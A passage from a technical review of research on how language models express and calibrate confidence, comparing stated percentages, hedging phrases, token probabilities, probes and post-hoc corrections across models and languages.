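On artificial data, the estimates fit the definitions. Epistemic uncertainty was low near the examples and fell as their number grew, while aleatoric uncertainty was highest where two classes overlapped. Results on real questions were mixed. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 15 yes/no examples from one dataset and used its uncertainty to detect questions from another. Epistemic uncertainty did this better than total uncertainty for four of six pairs of datasets. But for three of the six, its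 AUROC was below 0.5, so unfamiliar questions tended to receive lower epistemic uncertainty than familiar ones.

Chung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, intervene inside the model instead. They identify the attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) that contribute most to learning from examples. They add up these heads' outputs at the end of the prompt to get a summary of the task the model has inferred, then insert the sum about a third of the way through the layers. Because the inserted summary holds the inferred task fixed, they use the entropy of the resulting prediction as their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. They count the rest of the total entropy as epistemic.

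They also built a test for such methods. Flipping the labels of some examples, or mixing in questions with two correct answers, should raise aleatoric uncertainty. Rephrasing the final question and inserting odd characters should raise only epistemic uncertainty. In trials on artificial data, both kinds of uncertainty rose together in small models, whichever change they made. Larger models separated the two better.

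On multiple-choice questions about word meanings, the aleatoric estimate for Llama-2-70B had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of flipped labels, compared with 0.73 for total entropy. For the 7B version, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.18. The researchers also distorted the final question, which should not have changed the aleatoric estimate. Its correlation with the distortion was 0.03 for Llama-2-70B, close to the ideal of zero. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.29, almost the same as for total entropy, so the method barely separated the two kinds of uncertainty in that model.

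Flipped labels can also raise epistemic uncertainty. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) trained small six-layer transformers to infer a hidden rule, $z = ax + by \pmod p$, from examples of $x$, $y$ and $z$. They estimated a distribution over the models' weights and computed epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models drawn from it. When they replaced some of the $z$ values in the examples with random numbers, accuracy fell and both kinds of uncertainty rose. The size of the epistemic increase depended on which of two approximations of the weight distribution they used.

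They had expected the noise to raise mainly epistemic uncertainty, since it makes the rule harder to infer. It should have some effect of that kind. With $p = 7$, for example, the clean examples (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3) fix the rule at $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. If the final number in either example might be random, many other rules remain possible, so a model has to be unsure both which rule applies and how noisy the next answer will be.

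These small networks were trained only on arithmetic, and Chung and colleagues also found the weakest separation in small models, so large language models may react differently. But where noise raises both estimates, a user cannot tell from a high epistemic estimate whether the prompt needs more examples or corrections to the existing ones.

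## Three examples compared with none, and with a trained probe

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examples improve a model's confidence labels by asking three open models the same questions with three examples and with none. With the examples, stated confidence became slightly worse on trivia and slightly better on school maths. Interpreting the scores requires knowing what the labels were meant to predict, which differs from the target in most earlier work.

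### One answer or the success rate

A language model usually samples its answers, so it may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. A label can predict whether a particular answer is right, which Yang, Wu and colleagues call response calibration. It can also predict how often the model gets the question right over many runs, which they call capability calibration.

Let $C$ be 1 if a sampled answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $\mu$ be the model's success rate on the question, and let $s$ be the label. For one answer, the squared error is $(s-C)^2$. Since $C$ is only ever 0 or 1, $C^2$ equals $C$, and the average of both over many answers is $\mu$. The expected squared error is therefore

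$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-C)^2\bigr] = s^2 - 2s\mu + \mu = (s-\mu)^2 + \mu(1-\mu)$$

The term $(s-\mu)^2$ is the error against the success rate. The term $\mu(1-\mu)$ is the variance of a right-or-wrong outcome. Averaging over all the questions in a test gives the relation between the two Brier scores:

$$BS_{\text{capability}} = \mathbb{E}[BS_{\text{response}}] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

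Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and its label is 70%. A right answer has a squared error of 0.09 and a wrong one has 0.49, so the expected score for response calibration is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The score for capability calibration is 0, because the label equals the success rate. A label of 90% would score 0.25 for response calibration and 0.04 for capability calibration, so the difference is again 0.21.

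The derivation assumes that the label is the same whichever answer the model gives. A label written after the answer can score better on response calibration. If the label were 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one, its response calibration score would be a perfect 0, but its expected capability score would be 0.21.

A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs response calibration. The success rate is more useful before the model has answered, for instance to decide whether to send the question to a stronger model or how many attempts to make. A model with a 30% success rate has a $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, chance of at least one right answer in four attempts.

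Yang, Wu and colleagues estimated each success rate from 100 sampled answers. For a question that the model gets right half the time, the estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This sampling error raises the Brier score by at most 0.0025, and by the same amount for every method. They also found that the trivia questions Olmo-3-7B got wrong on a single attempt had success rates across the whole range from 0 to 100%.

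For labels fixed before the answer, the choice of target doesn't change the expected ranking of the methods, since they all share the variance term, but it does affect how noisy the comparison is. In simulations with gpt-oss-20b on 90 competition maths problems, the linear probe ranked first 6% of the time when methods were scored against one answer per problem, although stated confidence had the better capability score.

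### The scores with and without examples

The three models were Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model gave its confidence without first answering the question. The prompt asked how likely the model was to answer correctly, offered a scale of ten ranges from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", and told it to reason about its uncertainty before giving a probability.

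The P(True) prompt in this experiment also left out the answer. The prompt was "Are you able to answer the question correctly?", and the score was the normalised probability of "Yes", so the method is closer to Anthropic's P(IK) than to the original P(True). The linear probe's input was the model's activations at the last token of the question, averaged over the layers. The researchers trained one probe per model and dataset. For each of the two tests below, they used 7,473 training questions with measured success rates.

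The table gives capability Brier scores. The random baseline assigns each question a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

| Estimate | Olmo-3-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.2745 | 0.2865 | 0.2639 | 0.3119 | 0.3144 | 0.3195 |
| Stated confidence, no examples | 0.2717 | 0.2459 | 0.1204 | 0.0444 | 0.0455 | 0.0247 |
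| Stated confidence, three examples | 0.2802 | 0.2724 | 0.1217 | 0.0423 | 0.0429 | 0.0237 |
| P(True) | 0.1698 | 0.3253 | 0.2435 | 0.1266 | 0.0483 | 0.0299 |
| Linear probe | 0.1101 | 0.1163 | 0.1027 | 0.0364 | 0.0377 | 0.0291 |

On TriviaQA, the examples made stated confidence worse for all three models. It worsened most for Qwen3-8B (by 0.0265) and hardly changed for gpt-oss-20b. With examples, Olmo-3-7B's stated confidence was worse than random numbers. On GSM8K, stated confidence improved for all three models, by 0.0010 to 0.0026. These changes are small, and the comparison has no error bars, so the agreement between models is better evidence than the size of any one difference.

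The random baseline is easy to beat. Labelling every question with the model's average accuracy $a$ gives a score of at most $a(1-a)$, which on TriviaQA is 0.250 for Olmo-3-7B (49% accuracy) and 0.239 for Qwen3-8B (60%). Both models' stated confidence scored worse than this constant label, with or without examples. Scores on GSM8K were much lower mostly because the problems were easy. The models solved 93% to 96% of them, so a uniformly high label was nearly always close.

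Without examples, stated confidence on trivia was off by an average of 32 percentage points for Olmo-3-7B, 28 for Qwen3-8B and 17 for gpt-oss-20b. On GSM8K, it was off by less than 2 points for each model. The trivia labels therefore used a scale that didn't fit the task, which is the kind of error examples ought to correct. Anthropic's 20 examples largely corrected this kind of error in P(True), but those models were judging an answer in the prompt, and the labels were true or false rather than percentages.

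Yang, Wu and colleagues took the three examples from each dataset's training questions, but they do not report which confidence values they gave the examples or how they chose those values. This limits what we can conclude from the result. If the values were measured success rates, most GSM8K examples would have been labeled near 100%, and a model could have improved by copying those labels. Three trivia questions could easily have had rates of 100%, 0% and 60%, which give little idea of the average success rate. If the researchers made up the values, the examples contained no information about the models.

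### P(True), the probe and a correction from known answers

P(True) scored 0.3253 for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, worse than the random baseline's 0.2865. Across the study's seven datasets, it did worse than the baseline in five of 21 cases, four with Qwen3-8B and one with gpt-oss-20b. The worst scores, about 0.60 for both models, were on SimpleQA, where they answered 3% to 4% of the questions correctly.

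P(True) still separated easy questions from hard ones better than stated confidence did. On TriviaQA, its rank correlation with Qwen3-8B's success rates was 0.48, compared with 0.32 for stated confidence.

The researchers corrected the inaccurate values with isotonic regression, which uses questions with known success rates to replace each value with a better-fitting one, without reversing the order of any two. On TriviaQA, this lowered Qwen3-8B's score for P(True) from 0.3253 to 0.1476. It lowered gpt-oss-20b's score for stated confidence from 0.1204 to 0.0813, which is better than the probe's 0.1027, whereas three examples in the prompt had left that model's score almost unchanged. Someone with thousands of questions with known answers can therefore gain far more by correcting the labels afterwards than by putting three of those questions in the prompt.

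The probe's advantage also depended on those training questions coming from the subject it was tested on. Ten sampled answers per question were enough to train it about as well as 100. For Olmo-3-7B, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.2924 on trivia, worse than random numbers. For Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on trivia scored 0.2411 on GSM8K, while the model's stated confidence with three maths examples scored 0.0429. Only gpt-oss-20b's trivia probe transferred well to the maths problems (0.0273).

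### Five examples with hand-picked percentages

In *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024) judged examples more favourably, at least for large models. They compared 17 prompts on 11 instruction-tuned models and ten datasets. The models answered each question and then rated their answer, and the researchers scored the ratings against whether the answers were right. Two of the prompts were the basic prompt with either one or five examples added.

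The five examples had confidence values of 47%, 89%, 77%, 24% and 8%. The researchers chose them by hand to cover most of the scale, so that the model would not favour one part of it. The highest values were for the two right answers, that Italy is Europe's largest silk producer (89%) and that the 5 in 145,826 stands for five thousands (77%). The lowest was for the claim that the Moon has no weather because it lacks magnetic poles (8%).

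In these examples, as in any good set of labels, right answers have high values and wrong answers have low ones. But every model received the same values, so the examples contained no information about how often a particular model is right. Lin, Hilton and Evans instead gave GPT-3 labels based on its own accuracy on each kind of arithmetic problem.

For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, adding examples made the labels significantly less reliable. Their labels improved most when the prompt asked for the probability that the answer is correct instead of a "confidence score". For the larger models, which included GPT-4o and open models with 32 billion parameters or more, adding examples helped more than such changes in wording.

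Only the paper's charts show the effect of examples alone. Its best-known number, an average calibration error of 7% for the large models, comes from a prompt that combined five examples with a request for a "best guess", a probability between 0 and 1, and a longer explanation of what to consider, so we can't tell from it how much the examples contributed.

The scoring also favoured the prompts with examples, because the researchers removed every response whose confidence matched a value in the examples. They did this because the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, copied those values heavily. They left that model out of the analysis but applied the filter to the other models too. Copying is one of the main ways examples can do harm, and the scores exclude these responses even though a user would see the copied labels.

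The two studies agree fairly well on small models and trivia. Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B are about the size of the models that examples harmed in Yang, Tsai and Yamada's study, and examples harmed the larger gpt-oss-20b least. Size does not explain the small gains on GSM8K, though. Neither study tested a leading 2026 model.

Examples may also help when a separate model estimates the confidence. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia (2025) trained auxiliary models to estimate whether a language model's answers were right, and found that this method worked best with few-shot prompts. The auxiliary models outperformed both token probabilities and stated confidence on four datasets.

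### How labels drift towards the examples

GPT-3 tended to copy the last example when Lin, Hilton and Evans kept its prompt fixed. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) had already measured this tendency in ordinary classification, where the labels are words such as "Positive" and "Negative". With two film reviews as examples, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters classified 88.5% of new reviews correctly. Reversing the order of the two examples reduced this to 51.3%, about the level of guessing.

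They traced such swings to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in its training data. A label's position could outweigh its frequency. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of reviews negative.

The same happened with free answers. When the prompt contained four facts as examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the example answers, although repeating was right only 24.7% of the time. The model overused the answer from the last example by 16.1 percentage points and the one from the first by 8.5.

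The same biases could affect confidence labels, since they are labels too. Models also have a strong bias toward certain number tokens, which *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-Based Confidence Estimates for Classification* links to overconfidence.

To measure the bias of a particular prompt, Zhao and colleagues replaced the text to classify with one that has no content:

```
Input: Subpar acting.  Sentiment: Negative
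Input: Beautiful film.  Sentiment: Positive
Input: N/A  Sentiment:
```

Nothing about "N/A" is positive or negative, so an unbiased model should give each label 50%. GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction takes four steps:

1. Run the prompt with "N/A" and record the probability of each label, here 0.618 and 0.382. In their experiments, the researchers averaged the results for "N/A", an empty text and a mask marker.
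2. Run the prompt with the real text. Suppose it gives "Positive" 0.58 and "Negative" 0.42.
3. Divide each probability by the one recorded for the same label. This gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative".
4. Choose the label with the larger result. The answer changes from "Positive" to "Negative".

The correction needs no additional labelled data. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9% with four examples, and the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0% with eight. Accuracy fell slightly in a few cases.

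Zhao and colleagues called this method contextual calibration, but noted that they meant calibration in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale. They corrected the model's choice of label and did not try to make its probabilities match its accuracy.

The method is also harder to apply to confidence labels than to sentiment labels. An even split is a reasonable target for "N/A" when the labels are "Positive" and "Negative", but there is no clear target for the confidence in an empty answer to an empty question. For true/false labels, an even split assumes that half the model's answers are right. If the model is right 80% of the time on the task, the correction would remove some justified confidence.

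Later work found limits even for ordinary labels. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) reports that methods of this kind can misjudge the bias when the input has several sentences, and that Batch Calibration was a later response to such problems. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes tests on GPT-J, an open model, in which random numbers replaced the label names, so the model had to learn what each label meant from the examples. In those tests, Zhao and colleagues' correction did worse than no correction when the prompt had 8 to 16 examples.

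### More examples, and examples as a test

A longer and more varied prompt might reduce copying, but adding examples can also worsen calibration. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) varied the number of examples and measured the calibration of the model's token probabilities. Calibration error first rose as they added examples and then fell, so the worst results tended to come with only a few. This pattern was clear on film reviews and one test of logical inference, but the error fell from the start on news topics and stayed high on commonsense questions.

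The biases that Zhao and colleagues found may explain the rise. Accuracy often dropped when they went from no examples to one, because GPT-3 kept repeating the label in that example. A model that repeats a label can give it a high probability without being right more often. Three examples, the number in the 2026 comparison, may be enough to cause copying but too few to show how labels vary.

Results from newer models give less reason to add more examples. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that accuracy usually rises with the number of examples but calibration error improves only mildly. On one dataset about when a model should call a tool, calibration error grew with more examples while accuracy stayed about the same.

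They then used the examples as a small test of the model, since the correct label of each one is known. As the model reads the prompt, a program records which label the model would have predicted for each example, given only the earlier examples, and the probability it assigned to that label. If those predictions had an average confidence of 95% but only six of ten were right, a 95% prediction for the new question deserves less trust.

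The simplest correction of this kind fits a temperature to the predictions on the examples and applies it to the new question. Dhar and colleagues also trained CalibFormer, a small network with 0.61 million parameters that estimates the chance that the new prediction is right from the sequence of confidences and outcomes. They trained it once, on three language models and ten tasks, and tested it on other models and tasks. The table gives the average calibration error in per cent, with randomly chosen examples in the prompt.

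| Model | No correction | Temperature from the examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Subtracting an estimate of the prompt's bias, an approach that builds on the "N/A" test, made Phi-4-mini worse, with an error of 27.8%. *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning* proposed this method of estimating bias to improve accuracy. Most of CalibFormer's benefit came from using the model's confidence in each prediction and whether the previous prediction was right. A version limited to these two inputs had an average error of 5.47%, compared with 5.41% for the full version.

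The corrected results improved with more examples, while the uncorrected error barely changed. The extra examples therefore helped more as a record of the model's mistakes than as a pattern to follow. But five or ten predictions are a small sample. A model that is right 70% of the time will often get anywhere from five to nine out of ten examples right. CalibFormer had learned from other tasks how far to adjust from so few examples. Still, it could make a well-calibrated model slightly worse. For Qwen3.5-9B on product reviews, it raised the error from 4.9% to 5.4%.

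CalibFormer needs a probability for every possible label. When the researchers estimated these from 20 sampled labels instead of reading them from the model, the correction still worked well. They do not expect the method to extend easily to open-ended answers, where there is no short list of labels and what counts as right is often less clear.

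## Hedging words in seven languages compared with logits, samples and percentages

Percentages and true/false marks are easy to score, but people more often express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I think". In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) tested whether examples could teach GPT-3 when to use such phrases. They adapted the few-shot method of Lin, Hilton and Evans, using 48 example questions chosen so that the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the correct answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

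One set of prompts taught GPT-3 to mark doubt, using examples that included a phrase such as "I think" if the probability was below 50% and no phrase otherwise. The other prompts taught it to mark certainty, with a phrase such as "I'm sure" above 50% and nothing below. The two kinds of prompt carry the same information, because in both, a reader can tell from the presence or absence of a phrase whether the probability is above or below 50%.

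GPT-3 nevertheless learned to mark doubt better than certainty. On 100 trivia questions, its answers were right 73.8% of the time when it added a phrase of doubt and 82.9% when it did not. Its accuracy was 79.9% with a phrase of certainty and 78.9% without one, so phrases like "I'm sure" were almost no guide to whether an answer was right. Zhou and colleagues also computed an F1 score for how well the phrases matched GPT-3's own token probabilities. The best phrase of doubt scored 0.56 and the best phrase of certainty 0.53, while random guessing would score 0.45. A gap of 0.03 on so few questions is weak evidence, and the difference in accuracy is more convincing.

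How people use these phrases may explain the result. In the Stack Exchange part of a public training dataset, drawn from a group of question-and-answer websites, phrases of certainty occur 280 times per million words in questions but 104 times in answers. Phrases of doubt occur 222 times per million words in questions and 436 times in answers. Someone who writes "I'm sure it's a simple error" usually doesn't know the answer. Zhou and colleagues collected these counts to explain why GPT-3 answered less accurately when a prompt contained a phrase of certainty, but the same habits would also make "I'm sure" a poor label for right answers.

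The position of the phrase mattered more than its wording. 63% of answers were right when the phrase came before the answer ("I think it's Paris"), compared with 80% when it came after.

### From a phrase to a probability distribution

Zhou and colleagues needed only two categories, but a comparison with percentages requires a value for each phrase. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists three common ways to assign one: using values from human ratings, learning a mapping from a small set of rated phrases, and asking another language model to judge the phrase in context. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) used a Llama 4 model as the judge and found that it put phrases in the expected order, with "almost certain" far above "unlikely", though the values themselves could still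 be wrong.

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) assigns each phrase a value equal to the accuracy of the answers that contain it. If a model is right in 62% of the answers where it writes "probably", then "probably" counts as 62%. This value measures how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, but readers may understand the phrase differently. If a model were consistently right in half of the answers where it wrote "certainly", the word would get a stable value of 50% but still mislead readers who took it at its usual meaning.

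Human ratings avoid that problem, but raters disagree. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had five people rate each of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100. They dropped ratings far from the average for the intended level of confidence and kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. A small model trained on human ratings predicted the average for these sentences with a typical error of 7 points, compared with 14 points for GPT-5. Tao and colleagues concede that averaging hides real differences, since people could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as either 30% or 70%.

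A distribution can preserve those differences. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) suggest representing "Maybe" as Beta(2,2), a curve from 0 to 1 that peaks at 0.5. A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β, and its mean is α/(α+β). For a given mean, the curve is narrower when α+β is larger. Beta(3,1) and Beta(12,4) both have a mean of 0.75, but Beta(12,4) is much more concentrated around it.

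Terranova and colleagues fit such a curve to the lower and upper bounds that readers give for each phrase. The instructions for their readers give "I am quite sure the answer is A" as an example, with bounds of 60% and 90%. Suppose that two more readers choose 50–70% and 75–95%. If $F(x)$ is the share of the curve below $x$, and reader $i$ gives the bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$, a program searches for the α and β that maximise

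$$\sum_i \ln\bigl(F(u_i) - F(l_i)\bigr)$$

Each term is the logarithm of the share of the curve inside one reader's interval, so maximising the sum also maximises the product of the shares. The table compares three candidates with the same mean.

| Curve | Share in 60–90% | Share in 50–70% | Share in 75–95% | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3,1) | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Beta(12,4) | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
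| Beta(48,16) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

Beta(3,1) is too wide and leaves much of its probability outside every interval. Beta(48,16) is so narrow that it misses most of the interval from 50% to 70%. Beta(12,4) is the best of the three. A full search would also adjust the mean.

A curve scores well under the formula if it lies inside the readers' intervals, even if it doesn't fill them. If all three readers had answered 60–90%, any curve narrow enough to fit between those bounds would score almost perfectly, and the result would depend on where the search started and stopped. The width of a fitted curve therefore reflects disagreement between readers more than the vagueness each reader perceives.

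Models write many phrases that nobody has rated. To score a new one, the program converts it into an embedding, finds the seven most similar rated phrases, and averages their means and standard deviations, giving closer matches more weight. In a simplified example with three matches, the means are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.60, and the cosine similarities (a measure of how close two embeddings are) are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89. Terranova and colleagues' weighting gives the closest phrase 67% of the weight, the next 24% and the last 9%, for a mean of 0.72. In their tests, the predicted means were off by 7.5 points on average. A fine-tuned Llama model was off by 18 points, perhaps because there were too few rated phrases to train it well.

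Calibration error also has to be calculated differently when the label is a distribution. Wang and colleagues divide each answer among the bins according to how much of its distribution falls in each. With five equal bins, an answer labelled Beta(12,4) counts 9% towards the 40–60% bin, 56% towards the 60–80% bin and 35% towards the 80–100% bin. An answer labelled "75%" would count entirely towards the 60–80% bin.

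This makes the test harder for hedges than for percentages. If a model is right 75% of the time and labels every answer "75%", its calibration error is zero. If it instead labels every answer with a phrase whose distribution is Beta(12,4), the mean is still 75%, but with narrow bins the error is about 0.08 because much of the distribution lies above or below 75%.

### How readers in seven languages understood the phrases

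Terranova and colleagues collected their phrases from GPT-5 mini, which wrote answers at several levels of confidence in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. They chose 80 answers per language and recruited ten native speakers of each language to judge how sure the AI seemed from the wording alone, whether or not the answer was right.

The average width of the readers' intervals ranged from 22 points for Italian phrases to 29 points for Hindi phrases. At the lowest level of confidence, readers gave Italian and Hindi phrases higher values than those in the other languages. At the highest level, they gave Japanese phrases the lowest values. For a quarter of the Japanese phrases, the readers' intervals fell into separate groups with a gap between them. One such phrase means "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some readers took this double hedge to mean almost no confidence,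 and others took it to mean low to moderate confidence.

These differences may come from the phrases rather than the readers. The phrases are not translations of one another, so when asked for the lowest confidence, GPT-5 mini may have written less doubtful sentences in Italian than in German. The researchers also excluded readers whose ratings seemed careless, for instance those who gave a clearly doubtful phrase an upper bound above 60%. That left seven readers for Hindi and eight for Chinese. The rule is a sensible attention check, but it would also remove someone who really understands doubtful phrases that way. With so few people per language, one or two unusual readers can noticeably change a phrase's distribution.

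### Five estimates on multiple-choice questions

The main experiment covered 23 base and instruction-tuned variants of open models from the Qwen3.5, Aya Expanse, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and EuroLLM families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions in all seven languages. For two of the estimates, the prompt asked only for a letter, and the researchers used either the normalised probability of that letter or the agreement between ten samples. Other prompts asked for a letter and a percentage, or for a letter and a hedge. The hedge prompts included either no examples or five.

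Logits had the best calibration and discrimination. Agreement between samples was second overall, followed by hedges, and percentages had the worst calibration. Hedges did nearly as well as the better methods in some models. The format suits logits because the whole answer is one letter, and logits measure that letter's probability.

The models tended to give multiples of five, such as 25%, 50% and 75%. Ulmer and colleagues describe the same tendency in people, and Zhou and colleagues found peaks at multiples of five and ten when they counted percentages in training text. Rounding to the nearest five moves a label by at most 2.5 percentage points, so it can't explain much of the miscalibration. Labels limited to 25%, 50% and 75% could be further off.

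Both hedges and percentages sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in the chosen answer, although there were only four options. If the four probabilities add up to 100%, the most likely option must have at least 25%, so a lower label implies that another option is more likely than the one the model chose.

Terranova and colleagues show the effect of the five examples only in charts, with separate scores for each model, and they don't report a general improvement. The examples may be part of the reason. The three printed in the paper all have correct answers, but their hedges vary widely. The answer that antihistamines treat allergies comes "with very little confidence", while an answer about the best number of employees per manager comes with "I firmly believe this is the right answer". These labels show the model what hedges look like but not when to use them. A model that follows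 the pattern closely would vary its hedges at random. By contrast, Yang, Tsai and Yamada's percentages, though hand-picked, were higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Adding examples reduced the number of significant differences in scores between languages. Seven languages make 21 pairs, so four measures give 84 comparisons. Scores for hedges differed significantly in 42 of these without examples and in 16 with five examples. This doesn't establish that examples make a model treat languages more equally. The researchers point out that scores for the verbalised methods vary more, which makes real differences harder to detect.

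The token probabilities were also less well calibrated when the prompt asked for a hedge. The calibration error of the logits averaged 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter, and was 0.28 when the prompt included five hedged examples. The model writes its letter before the hedge, so the difference must come from the prompt, not from the hedge itself. The second prompt adds both the request for a hedge and the five examples, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The examples might have drawn the model towards certain letters, as GPT-3 was drawn towards certain labels in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A later section describes other details of a prompt that can change token probabilities.

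A user who has access to logits would therefore do better to ask for the answer alone and compute the confidence from the logits. Asking for the answer and a confidence label in one prompt gives a readable label but worsens the logit estimate, which is the more accurate of the two.

### Free-form answers

The ranking changed when the researchers removed the options. They gave 500 questions per language to five instruction-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and compared the models' hedges with the mean probability of each answer's tokens. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to grade the answers as right or wrong.

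| Estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.537 | 0.489 | 0.554 | 27.7% |
| Hedges, no examples | 0.490 | 0.405 | 0.564 | 25.1% |

Hedges did better on all three measures of confidence, but neither estimate was useful. Both AUROC values are close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing. A model that gave every answer 25% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.19 at this level of accuracy. If the hedges conveyed too much confidence throughout, as these scores suggest, they averaged about 74% confidence for answers that were right a quarter of the time.

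The mean token probability is also a weaker measure than the probability of an option letter, since it can be high for an answer that the model would rarely give. The researchers say it reflects fluency more than correctness. The result shows that hedges can beat this average on free-form questions, but the test did not include P(True), repeated samples or percentages, so it does not settle the overall ranking.

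Tao and colleagues used larger models to compare hedges with percentages on free-form questions from SimpleQA. They gave no examples, and either asked the question plainly or added an instruction to hedge when uncertain. Each cell in this table gives the ECE and then the AUROC.

| Model | Hedges, plain question | Hedges, with instruction | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.72 |
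| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 / 0.62 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.19 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.53 |

Whether hedges work better than percentages depends on the model. A single instruction made hedges much better than percentages at separating right from wrong answers for Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B, but it hardly affected GPT-5, whose percentages worked far better than its hedges. Refusals count as zero confidence in the AUROC values, so some of Claude's improvement may come from more refusals rather than better hedges. All three models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones.

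A system can also choose the hedge instead of leaving the choice to the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) first estimates confidence by another method, such as agreement between 20 samples, and corrects the estimate using questions with known answers. A program then finds five phrases whose Beta distributions are closest to the corrected estimate, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer. When the estimate came from repeated samples, this method cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three datasets. It also did better than telling the model to hedge.

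The readers in that experiment were three small language models, which rated both the phrases in the collection and the rewritten answers. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the models' agreement with their own ratings of the phrases. Yeh and colleagues compared the models' ratings with human ones, but the size of the benefit for human readers remains uncertain.

### English and the other languages

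In Terranova and colleagues' main experiment, English had the best average score on every measure. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French. Models also answered more questions correctly in English, which alone could explain the difference. If a model uses equally strong hedges in two languages but makes more mistakes in one, it will be more overconfident in that language.

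To check this, the researchers fitted a regression predicting calibration error from language, model and method, and then added accuracy. Accuracy explained a further 13% of the variation, but language remained a significant predictor. At the same accuracy, calibration still tended to be better in English. Accuracy mattered most for percentages, and language mattered a great deal for hedges without examples.

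Part of the remaining gap for hedges could come from how they were measured. The program that matches new phrases to rated ones uses multilingual embeddings, which the researchers warn may impose English ideas of which phrases are similar. This can't be the whole explanation, because the logits and repeated samples also showed language gaps, and neither involves phrases. Those gaps were smaller but more consistent.

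All seven languages have large amounts of training text, so the study provides little evidence about languages with much less. It found no significant difference between model families in how far English was ahead, but it tested so few models in each family that it might have missed one.

### Opposite effects of instruction tuning

Instruction tuning generally made logits and repeated samples better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it made their calibration worse. It improved the calibration of hedges and percentages. Calibration also tended to improve with model size for all methods.

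The loss of calibration in logits is consistent with Anthropic's 2022 finding that training on human feedback made a model's probabilities too extreme. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tuned three base models and measured this loss across 42 languages. The table gives the calibration error on multiple-choice questions before and after tuning on OpenHermes, one of their datasets.

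| Model | Base model | Tuned | Tuned with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |

Accuracy rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points, while confidence rose much more. For Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, confidence rose with no gain in accuracy. But on a second, harder set of questions, tuning slightly reduced Mistral-7B's error, from 0.150 to 0.132.

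Ordinary tuning pushes the probability of each correct next token towards 100%. Label smoothing lowers this target during training. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target is slightly over 90%, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over all other tokens. This removed most or all of the added error on these questions and hardly changed accuracy. Only whoever trains the model can apply label smoothing, so it is not available through a prompt.

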